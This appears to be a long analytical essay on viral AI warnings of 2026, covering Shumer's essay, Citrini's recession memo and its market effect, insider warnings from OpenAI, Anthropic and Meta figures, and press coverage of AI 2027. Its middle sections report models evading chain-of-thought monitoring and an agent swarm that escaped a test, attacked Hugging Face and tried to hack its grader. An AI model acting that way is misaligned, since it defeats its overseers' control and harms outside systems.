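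Several readers thought AI had written the text. Jeffrey Bilbro, editor of the Front Porch Republic, called it "AI-generated word salad", and Pavón had no doubt that Shumer had used AI. In Fortune's version, Shumer thanks three people for reviewing drafts and does not credit AI. The Washington Post's Megan McArdle replied to Bilbro that if machine-written text could persuade so many people, that was a reason to take AI's disruptive power more seriously. Such text would show that AI can write persuasively, but not that it can do a lawyer's or an accountant's job.

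The most damaging objection concerns Shumer's record. In 2024 he released an AI model called Reflection 70B and promoted it as the world's best open-source model. Independent researchers could not reproduce its results, and it appeared to be a wrapper around Anthropic's Claude. Shumer apologised and said he had got ahead of himself. The critic Ed Zitron brought this up again after the essay appeared. The essay relies on readers trusting Shumer's word on how well a new model works, and he had been wrong about that before.

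Shumer replied that he had not meant to scare people. According to Wikipedia's article *Something Big Is Happening*, he told CNBC that his core message was that workers should start using and experimenting with AI. Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, two AI policy specialists, argued in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026) that anyone who opens with a pandemic that killed millions must expect to frighten people. Shumer's reply also did not address the objection about evidence.

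### The memo from June 2028

James van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research, wrote that he had spent 100 hours on its essay, according to Fortune (2026). Shah contributed the idea. Van Geelen was known for betting against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed, and his newsletter had more than 119,000 subscribers. The essay is written as a quarterly memo to investors, headed *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026). It includes invented news headlines about real companies, with future dates and credits to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times.

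In the memo, AI agents become good enough to replace office workers, so companies cut staff, profits rise and share prices climb until October 2026. The companies spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more staff. People who have lost their jobs spend less, so firms that sell to consumers earn less and cut costs by buying more AI. Citrini calls this a loop "with no natural brake".

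In an ordinary recession, falling sales discourage companies from investing. Citrini uses an example to explain why AI spending would keep growing. A company that spends $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI cuts its spending on employees to $70 million and raises its spending on AI to $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Because the switch saves money, weak sales give the company a reason to buy more AI.

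The damage is large because the lost jobs are well paid. Citrini states that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and estimates that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%. One invented character, a product manager on $180,000 a year, ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. Many others also become drivers, which pushes down wages for existing ones.

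AI agents also damage companies that profit from customers' habits. An agent compares every delivery service instead of opening DoorDash, and avoids card fees of 2% to 3% by paying in digital currency. Software companies then default on loans from private investment funds, some of which hold the savings of life insurance customers. Finally, investors begin to doubt the $13 trillion mortgage market, because even borrowers with excellent credit took out their loans expecting to keep their salaries.

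### What happened to share prices on 23 February

Citrini published its essay on a Sunday, and by Monday's close the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen 1.0% and a fund that tracks software shares had fallen 4.7%. The table shows closing prices from *Stock Market Update* (2026), by the financial news service Briefing.com, alongside the other explanations for the falls that reporters gave that day.

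| Company | Fall on 23 February | Named in the memo? | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Claude could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old programming language |
| Datadog (software) | 11.3% | No | General fears about AI and software |
| CrowdStrike (cybersecurity) | 9.8% | No | New Anthropic tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Yes | Worries about software companies and about a rival fund's limits on withdrawals |
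| Capital One (cards and banking) | 8.8% | Yes | None specific |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | None specific |

The three largest falls in the table were at companies the memo does not name, and Anthropic's products offer a direct explanation for two of them. The falls at payment companies are the best evidence that Citrini moved prices. Mastercard also fell about 6%, and Briefing.com linked the group's losses to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners, one of the memo's central claims. DIGIT cites a CNBC report that Wall Street traders were mentioning the memo by name.

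Tariffs were the main competing explanation for the fall in the wider market. On the Friday the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and on the Saturday he announced a replacement rate of 15%. The Associated Press led with the tariffs in Choe (2026), *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, and did not mention Citrini. Sosnick (2026), a strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, noted that the index opened roughly flat and briefly rose before AI fears took hold. But this timing doesn't settle the matter, because investors had known about both the tariffs and the memo since the weekend.

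Software shares had also been falling for weeks. On 5 February, before either essay appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that those in one fund had lost almost $1 trillion in value in seven days. Shumer cites a $1 trillion loss as a sign of what is coming, so in this case the market influenced the essay. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6% on 12 February. That was a bigger drop than on the day after Citrini's memo. The index closed at 6,832.76, about five points below its close on 23 February. No source connects the 12 February fall to Shumer's essay, which had appeared two days earlier.

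Van Geelen's explanation fits this pattern. In *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, Albert Fahrutdinov draws on a Bloomberg interview to report that the reaction surprised van Geelen, who would not have made the memo free if he had expected it. Van Geelen thought the memo had given already worried investors a worst case to focus on. He also said that Citrini had not bet against DoorDash, American Express or the software company ServiceNow, all named in the memo, and its model portfolio still included AI shares such as Nvidia. Shah has a more direct interest. He runs an AI assistant called Littlebird, and eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* points out that his scenario is more likely to come true if products like Littlebird succeed.

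In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which staged a Martian invasion as a news broadcast. By Krugman's account, thousands of Americans panicked. He thought they were ready to panic because the Depression had just worsened and war was approaching, much as tariffs and a possible attack on Iran had unsettled investors in 2026. Like the broadcast, the memo used invented news. But some of Welles's listeners thought the invasion was real, whereas Citrini's preface calls the memo a scenario and its events are set in the future. An investor who knew this could still sell because the argument seemed plausible or because others were likely to sell.

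### Would mass layoffs shrink the economy?

Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, responded within days. Its strategist Frank Flight pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the share of people using AI daily at work was stable. These figures are evidence against an imminent collapse, but they do not contradict the memo, in which advertisements for software jobs fall only in November and December 2026.

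Flight also doubted that companies would adopt AI as fast as AI improves. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, partly because firms have to reorganise around them. And if companies tried to replace most office workers at once, demand for computing power would drive up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. But in Citrini's memo, an AI agent costing $200 a month does the work of the $180,000 product manager, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the human became cheaper.

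The main economic objection is that one person's spending is another's income. If measured output rises, someone must be buying it, as consumption, investment, government spending or exports. In Citrini's example, a company cuts its wage bill by $30 million, of which $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. If the workers would have spent 90% of that money and its new recipients spend 50%, total spending falls by $12 million, not $30 million. It falls by less if lower prices let other customers buy more. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Lichtenberg (2026) in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, made the related point that AI's owners can't collect billions in revenue unless many people can afford what it produces.

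This is a strong objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP", Citrini's name for output that never circulates through the economy. It is weaker against the memo's later stages, in which the economy shrinks. Flight concludes that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption, near-total replacement of workers, no government response, almost no new investment and unlimited computing power. The memo assumes that governments respond slowly, but Flight thinks democracies would act.

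Krugman is also sure that Citrini has the economics wrong, with one exception. If the people and firms that lose from AI had large debts, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of this, but his essay does not discuss the second half of the memo, which tries to make that case with software loans and mortgages. The essay also describes the memo as mainly about middlemen such as DoorDash, although the memo's loop begins with layoffs. The amount of vulnerable debt is the part of the dispute that evidence could settle, but neither side measured it.

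History supports a milder version of Citrini's story, in which workers miss out on growth for a long time but the economy doesn't collapse. In early industrial Britain, output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period that the economist Robert Allen named the Engels' pause. Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

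### Jobs data in late 2026

By November 2026 the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The decline began almost three years before either essay. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and treats AI as a possible cause. This is a different and slower process than Citrini's loop, which starts with layoffs.

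The evidence on young workers, whom Amodei's prediction concerns most, is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada, as Head Topics reported in November, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Citadel Securities' point about slow adoption has held up better than Shumer's urgency. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in the third quarter of 2026.

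None of this refutes the memo's later chapters, in which a recession begins in the first half of 2027 and new unemployment claims surge in the third quarter of that year.

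## What happened when AI company leaders and staff published their own warnings?

Shumer and Citrini wrote from outside the companies that build the most advanced AI models. People who run or work for those companies have also published long texts, Dario Amodei most often. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is not a natural on camera, as Weinberg observes in *AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, and he publishes his highest-stakes messages as essays on his own website.

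### From promises to warnings

The early essays were mostly hopeful. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei asks what could go right if powerful AI arrives and people manage its risks. His central estimate is that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He does not expect faster progress, because experiments on living things take time, data are often missing, and trials and laws add delays. He extends the reasoning to mental illness, poverty and government, with less confidence about the last two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still holds that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

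Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was just as hopeful in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), a much shorter blog post. He thought the takeoff towards superintelligence had already begun and would feel gentle, because people get used to each advance and then want the next one. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026 and thought robots might do useful physical work in 2027. AI was already helping with AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process behind an intelligence explosion. Altman wanted to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and spread it so widely that no person, company or country controls too much of it.

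*The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the risks Amodei had mostly left out in 2024. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times, and to judge the threat it poses. The geniuses might turn on people, help someone make a biological weapon, help a government or company seize power, put a great many people out of work, or change society faster than it can adapt. To keep AI from turning on people, he proposes a written constitution that shapes the model in training, constant monitoring, and laws that make companies publish their safety practices (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also calls the money at stake a trap because it makes restraint so hard.

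Kahn thought the remedies more valuable than the warnings. Some people who worry more about AI than Amodei does thought he had understated the danger. Amodei treats the idea that a superintelligence would relentlessly pursue a single narrow goal as a hidden assumption. One objector in the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* calls it a carefully argued conclusion.

### The week of 6 to 13 September 2026

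Constantin (2026) pointed out in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that two posts OpenAI published on Sunday 6 September, three days after releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, were in tension with each other. In one, the company reported that its researchers got 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. In the other, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Altman reposted Pachocki's post and called it important.

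Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that engineers grow an AI system more than they design it, by repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power. As a result, they cannot fully describe how it works. Training can teach it to behave well in familiar situations, but no theory predicts what it will do in new ones. OpenAI has therefore relied on reading the model's chain of thought. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there.

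Pachocki disclosed that OpenAI's evaluations show this check weakening. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. If nothing changes, he expects AI to drive more of its own development over the next few years. He wants companies to slow down voluntarily until shared safety standards exist, and governments to prioritize international coordination.

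On Monday the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz praised the warning in a reply also titled *An Alien Mind*, but saw a weakness in OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher and have it work on alignment (Mowshowitz, 2026). A system that can do alignment research looks much like one that can speed up AI in general. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could have made its models better at mathematics but prioritized self-improvement and automated alignment research instead. Mowshowitz would have preferred that OpenAI prioritize mathematics.

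On Tuesday 8 September the Wall Street Journal reported that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was leaving Anthropic and the industry. Parekh quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In seven posts on X that evening, Pacific time, he accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He was optimistic about agreements between American laboratories, but thought that preventing a global race would be harder and might require a temporary ban on improving models.

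Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate". Hubinger also put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, over this decade according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) and over ten years according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). The annual risk is more than twice as high if he meant this decade.

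Also on Wednesday, the Chinese site Huxiu republished a commentary on Pachocki's essay under a headline urging readers not to let Silicon Valley's talk of brakes frighten them. The commentator argued that a man who says his own company must stay fastest and everyone should slow down will only ever achieve the first of these. In the commentator's view, a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. The commentator also objected to the claim that AI is grown, since people choose the data, the training method and when to stop. That is a fair point about responsibility, but Pachocki's claim is that making those choices does not let anyone predict the result.

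The story kept spreading on Thursday and Friday. Coxon told Axios he had left two months before his stock options vested, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, giving two reasons to slow AI development. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

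In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because models were so weak that studying them for faults would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. Within hours, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis had backed the essay.

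Amodei said of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Both of Amodei's reasons predate the thread, although the timing makes his essay look like a reply to it. The essay's title also echoes *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter that Pachocki had signed. paddo reported that the thread had 169 million views by Sunday 13 September.

### Why a thread travelled further than the essays

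Coxon's seven posts total about 340 words. Amodei's essay is more than ten times as long, and Shumer's, which had a highest reported count of 82 million views, is about fifteen times as long. In the opening post, Coxon says in 39 words who he is, what he did and what he accuses the companies of, so people could take in the whole accusation while scrolling, whereas someone scrolling past a link to an essay sees little more than its title. Someone who views a post this short is also more likely to have read it.

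A resignation is also more newsworthy than another essay by a chief executive. But brevity and a resignation were not enough on their own. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team where Aschenbrenner worked, resigned in 2024 and explained why on X. By paddo's count, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views, which puts Leike's at about six million, although Coxon was much less senior. By the time Coxon posted in 2026, AI agents had attacked a real company, and OpenAI's chief scientist had published his warning two days earlier. Senior colleagues also backed Coxon in public almost immediately. Nobody has separated the effects of these factors.

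The thread's shortness also limits what it can prove. Coxon does not explain how AI would kill anyone, and readers have to take his word for what executives admit in private. Pachocki gives three specific reasons why monitoring is getting harder, and other researchers can test these reasons on their own models.

### What the author's position adds and what it costs

Insiders know things that outsiders cannot find out. No independent group could have discovered in September that OpenAI trusted its main safety check less than before. Hubinger's reply was similarly informative, because someone whose job is to make Anthropic's models safe has little reason to say there is no plan if one exists. But insiders also decide what to disclose. Pachocki bases his expectation of self-improvement on "internal results" that he does not describe. Amodei concedes that even Anthropic's risk reports, which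 run to hundreds of pages, have this flaw, since "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". This is his best argument for giving outsiders access. Brittney Ball, who grades companies on their documentation, picks up on his admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

Leaders can also act on what they write. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project could only recommend policies, while Amodei could commit Anthropic to evaluators in the same essay that proposed them. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes Altman promising that OpenAI would do the same. Critics can check whether companies keep such commitments. For example, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would stop scaling on its own "as needed", and outsiders can at least ask whether it ever does.

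Readers cannot easily separate these warnings from the companies' interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Anthropic was winning that competition, preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a market worth $30 trillion, so Karpf questions whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Amodei's own text gives this worry some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down together.

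Self-interest does not show that a warning is false, and a company about to sell shares also takes a risk when it says its industry could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the idea that Amodei is protecting his market position and sees him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Neither reading can be proved from the essays. Others go further than Karpf and call the warnings a form of marketing. Coxon anticipated this charge, writing that they were "not a marketing stunt". He was better placed than Amodei to deny it because he had given up his stake in the company.

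### Alexandr Wang's post

On Sunday 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted *Superintelligence is Arriving* on X. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison, and wrote that the proof had come "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand". He concluded that models will clearly be intelligent enough to automate all AI research, and that the remaining obstacles are know-how in particular fields, experiments and "plumbing". He found it hard to imagine people controlling unconstrained self-improvement or an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. But he also called it lazy thinking in the industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is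 how to build it safely.

Wang's post had more than 8 million views in half a day, according to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jon Favreau, formerly President Obama's chief speechwriter, and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly were both alarmed. Favreau called on elected officials to stop the laboratories from handing control of humanity to machines. Most of the reaction Lichtenberg and Giella describe was to the danger, so Wang wrote again to stress that "this path is not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted laboratories to use most of their computing power to serve customers. Meta had meanwhile raised the lower end of its planned spending for 2026 from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, mostly because of AI.

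Zuckerberg had published his own essay in August in reply to the genre. He was surprised that AI developers talk so much about doom, and did not understand why anyone who believed AI would eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance "would rush to build that future". Three months later, the same question could be asked of his own chief AI officer.

### "Why are they still building it?"

Coxon's thread had answered this question differently for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. Pachocki answers that the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is defence, because only powerful, aligned AI can protect computer systems against rogue or hostile AI. He adds that this must not excuse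 recklessness.

Amodei gave his fullest reply in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, the risk depends on how people build AI, so a careful company can lower it, including for its rivals. He calls this a "race to the top". For example, when a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He insists that he does not mean a race to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, which is close to how Coxon had described Anthropic's reasoning.

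Amodei also accepts part of the criticism. He says that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field, and he admits that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tradeoff. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. He then outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

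The recruitment story is a plausible mechanism for the race to the top, but Amodei's evidence for it is his own experience. Nobody outside the company can tell how much it has improved safety, or how much Anthropic's success has sped up everyone else. The promise to stop is also hard to test, since he does not describe what evidence would change his mind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Bauschard had made a similar complaint about China in *The Race to What?* (September 2026). He agrees that the United States cannot stop alone, but asks which capabilities a lead would have to cover and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, Americans may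 not be the ones controlling it.

Coxon and Amodei disagree less about the danger than about whether there is a better course than continuing. Coxon wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course is available. Amodei's case for continuing depends on there being no better course. A serious attempt to reach an agreement with China would provide the strongest evidence on whether one exists.

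## Who read them, and how did the press report them?

Coxon's seven posts on X had 169 million views within five days. The *AI 2027* website had about a million visitors in its first few weeks. Views and visitors are different measures, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### What the numbers count

X counts a view even if the person scrolls straight past the post. A unique visitor has opened the page, usually by following a link, but anyone who opens the site on a phone and again on a laptop counts as two visitors. A video view means somebody started the video, whether they watched for a minute or three hours. Newsletter subscribers have given an email address, which takes more interest than a click, though some never open the emails.

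Adding these figures would count the keenest people several times. Someone who saw a post about *AI 2027* on X, watched the Dwarkesh Patel interview, opened the site on two devices and subscribed to the team's newsletter would appear five times. Comparing the figures is also misleading, because X counts people who scroll past a post, while a website counts only those who open it. The counts miss some readers altogether. In the Lawfare podcast by Frazier and colleagues, the host said he had listened to part of the scenario while out running. Someone who read a PDF emailed by a colleague would not add to the visitor count either.

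The main audience figures for *AI 2027* come from Kokotajlo and colleagues, who reported about a million unique visitors in the AI Futures Project's funding request and 166,000 viewers of the Patel interview. The team also credited the scenario with bringing its blog 5,000 subscribers but gave no earlier total, so the percentage growth is unclear. By mid-April, views on X were at about the 70th to 75th percentile of Lifland's pre-launch forecast.

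Estimating the number of readers from a million visitors requires assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the people used two devices, so the million visitors were 800,000 people. If 50% of them left within a minute and 20% of the rest read through to an ending, 80,000 people finished the scenario. If 80% left within a minute and 10% of the rest finished, the total is 16,000. If 30% left within a minute and 40% of the rest finished, the total is 224,000. These percentages are invented, but they all fit the published count. The highest figure is hard to believe because the PDF is 71 pages long.

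The interview figure has the same weakness. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast listing, the discussion of the scenario's branch point starts 1 hour 24 minutes in, and the discussion of misalignment after two hours. The average viewer of the 80,000 Hours film watched 29% of it. Someone who watched the same share of the Patel interview would have stopped after about 53 minutes, before either discussion.

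### Officials and laboratory staff

A document can matter without a large audience if the right people read it. Evidence about such readers can be graded as on the record when a named reader has spoken publicly, author-reported when the authors describe their own audience, and hearsay when a journalist mentions unnamed readers.

The best evidence concerns JD Vance, the US vice president, who told Douthat (2025), "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." The interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, came out on 21 May, six days after Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo. Douthat had asked how much Vance worried about AI, given that the show's last guest had been prophesying imminent doom. Vance was relaxed about jobs, arguing that cash machines had not put bank tellers out of work. He worried more about teenagers growing attached to chatbots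 and a world in which nobody's bank account is secure.

Neither man named *AI 2027*, but no other paper fits the remark as well. Douthat replied that anyone who had read the paper had got the gist and moved on, so Vance never explained what he thought of the scenario or how much of it he had read. The worries he had just listed were not about AIs seizing power. Douthat then asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. A race with China is central to *AI 2027*, but the idea was already common in Washington before April 2025, so his answer is not evidence of what he learned from reading it.

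Even so, journalists now mention the remark when they introduce the team. Axios' *First look* (2026), on the release of *AI 2040*, describes the earlier scenario as one that Vance had read. That is accurate, but the only known basis for it is one sentence in an interview mostly about religion, immigration and trade.

| Audience | Document | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | *AI 2027* | His own remark to Douthat | On the record |
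| Ivanka Trump | *Situational Awareness* | Her praise on social media | On the record, but she held no office |
| OpenAI staff | *AI 2027* | A talk that team members gave there | Reported by the authors |
| Staff of AI companies and of think tanks close to government | *AI 2027* | Lifland's account of discussions there | Reported by the authors |
| Senior officials in Washington | The team's tabletop exercise | Several sessions planned for May 2025 | Reported by the authors, as a plan |
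| Policymakers and national security officials | *Situational Awareness* | Fortune, naming nobody | Hearsay |
| "Policy circles" | *Situational Awareness* | The New York Times column in The Star, naming nobody | Hearsay |

The tabletop exercises reached far fewer people than the website, but each lasted about four hours. The AI Futures Project had run about 35 of them when it asked for funding in 2025. With 8 to 14 players each, that is about 280 to 490 people, or fewer if some played twice. The team wrote that demand had spread entirely by word of mouth, and that two players said the game had made them change careers.

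But these players were mostly not readers of *AI 2027*. Lifland told Lawfare in mid-April that about 30 games had already taken place, and the team had used them to work out the story, so the players are better evidence of who helped shape the scenario than of who read it. The sessions for senior officials had not yet happened. If they went well, the team thought it might reach hundreds of people in Washington that year. The funding request shows that the team wanted to reach officials and expected to find some willing to play, but not who came.

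The talk at OpenAI is striking because Kokotajlo had left that company over safety concerns. Team members also spoke at Harvard and at the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The heads of AI companies seem to have been less interested. A BBC reporter thought they were deliberately ignoring or avoiding the scenario, according to the Pidgin-language article *Na so AI fit take destroy human beings for 2027?* from the summer of 2025.

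Some OpenAI staff heard Aschenbrenner's argument before *Situational Awareness* was published. A former employee told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had previewed its themes in a talk at a company-wide meeting. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose two years at OpenAI overlapped with Aschenbrenner's, wrote on his blog that the essay was among the most extraordinary documents he had ever read. He told Fortune he had sensed that "some general or national security person" would read it and decide to act. Aaronson was describing an expectation, but Fortune also reports that officials passed the essay around. That may well be right, but outsiders can't check it. Fortune's reporter spoke to more than a dozen people who knew Aschenbrenner, as well as to investors and industry insiders, many of them anonymously.

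Investors are the best-documented audience for *Situational Awareness*. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, said he found the essay provocative, put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund and became an adviser to it. Nat Friedman and Patrick Collison, who were among the fund's first backers, are weaker evidence of the essay's influence because both knew Aschenbrenner before it came out. Friedman reportedly contacted him in 2023 after reading one of his blog posts, and Collison met him at a dinner in 2021.

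### Stories about a forecast and stories about a man

Journalists treated the two documents very differently. In the Times column that The Star reprinted, Kevin Roose described *AI 2027* as "a piece of rigorously researched science fiction" and spent most of the column on its milestones. He agreed that powerful AI was coming soon but doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they needed. He quoted Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, who thought the forecast was not grounded in scientific evidence. Roose and his co-host Casey Newton then interviewed Kokotajlo on the April 2025 Hard Fork episode *Big Tech's Tariff Chaos + A.I. 2027 + Llama Drama*. One of them bet that a good number of the predictions in *AI 2027* would have come true by 2027.

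The interviews that followed reached people with very different politics and interests, from Glenn Beck's conservative audience to Lawfare's listeners. The statistician Nate Silver and the writer Maria Konnikova, both poker players, discussed the scenario on their podcast Risky Business and debated whether an AI could manipulate people as easily as it does in the story.

Fortune's long profile of Aschenbrenner, published in the autumn of 2025, is mostly about his age, his firing from OpenAI and his fund. It covers the argument of *Situational Awareness* in a few paragraphs and never gives his date for AGI. It does include his comparison with early 2020, when a few people saw that Covid would spread exponentially. Aschenbrenner wrote that all he could do then was "buy masks and short the market". The critics cited in the profile were mainly unnamed former colleagues, who objected to his motives.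 Some thought he had sold out by turning warnings about AI into a pitch to investors, although others agreed with most of his predictions.

The writers' choices explain part of the difference. Kokotajlo's team gave interviews to almost anyone and had no fund for journalists to write about. Aschenbrenner talked to Patel for four hours when the essay came out, but declined to comment for Fortune's profile. His fund also gave journalists new developments to report after the essay was no longer news.

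### What happened to the date

Most of the reporting on *AI 2027* focused on that single year. The team meant 2027 as the most likely year, with later years still likely in total. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained this with three shocks that could delay AI, namely a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Suppose each has a 30% chance. A story built from the most likely events would leave out all three, because each will probably not happen. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, so a story with none of them is unlikely to come true.

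The first big newspaper story left out the caveat, and Kokotajlo was partly responsible. He told Roose that the team predicted AIs "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Roose added that the team expected this within two to three years, and gave no odds. A week later, when a Hard Fork host asked what was very likely to happen in the next couple of years, Kokotajlo declined to say "very likely" and put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 50%. That is hard to reconcile with what he told Roose, because an AI better than people at everything must also be better at coding, and is therefore less likely to arrive by then than the coder. On Lawfare, he moved his 50% date for the coder to early 2028 and called the scenario "just one of many possible futures".

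Kokotajlo's caveat that AGI might well come after 2027 survived in long conversations, where he had time to volunteer it or a host asked how sure he was, but not in headlines. The Times ran Douthat's interview with him under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", a day before it published an article on reasons to doubt that AGI was near. Readers would have had trouble learning of the caveat from either headline.

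By August, coverage had also changed the date of human extinction. In the scenario's race ending, the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. According to the description of BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025), a video published on 1 August, the paper predicts that AI "will go rogue in 2027" and cause extinction within a decade. The video's narrator puts the killing in the mid-2030s, after years in which people are happy with their AI leaders. Three days later, Kanchwala (2025) presented the video in *Will AI Destroy Humanity In The Next Ten Years?*, an article for the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, and gave the date as 2037. That date is not in the scenario and appears to come from adding the BBC's decade to 2027.

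The BBC World Service film is fairer than its description. The narrator mentions that the scenario also has a less deadly ending, and a team member describes it, including the danger of leaving so much power with a tiny group. Gary Marcus, the main critic in the film, calls the scenario "not impossible, but extremely unlikely to happen soon" but praises it for making people think. The summary at the top of the description mentions the debate over the scenario's likelihood but covers only the ending in which humanity dies out. The film also uses AI-generated video, which probably made the events look more certain than they do in the text.

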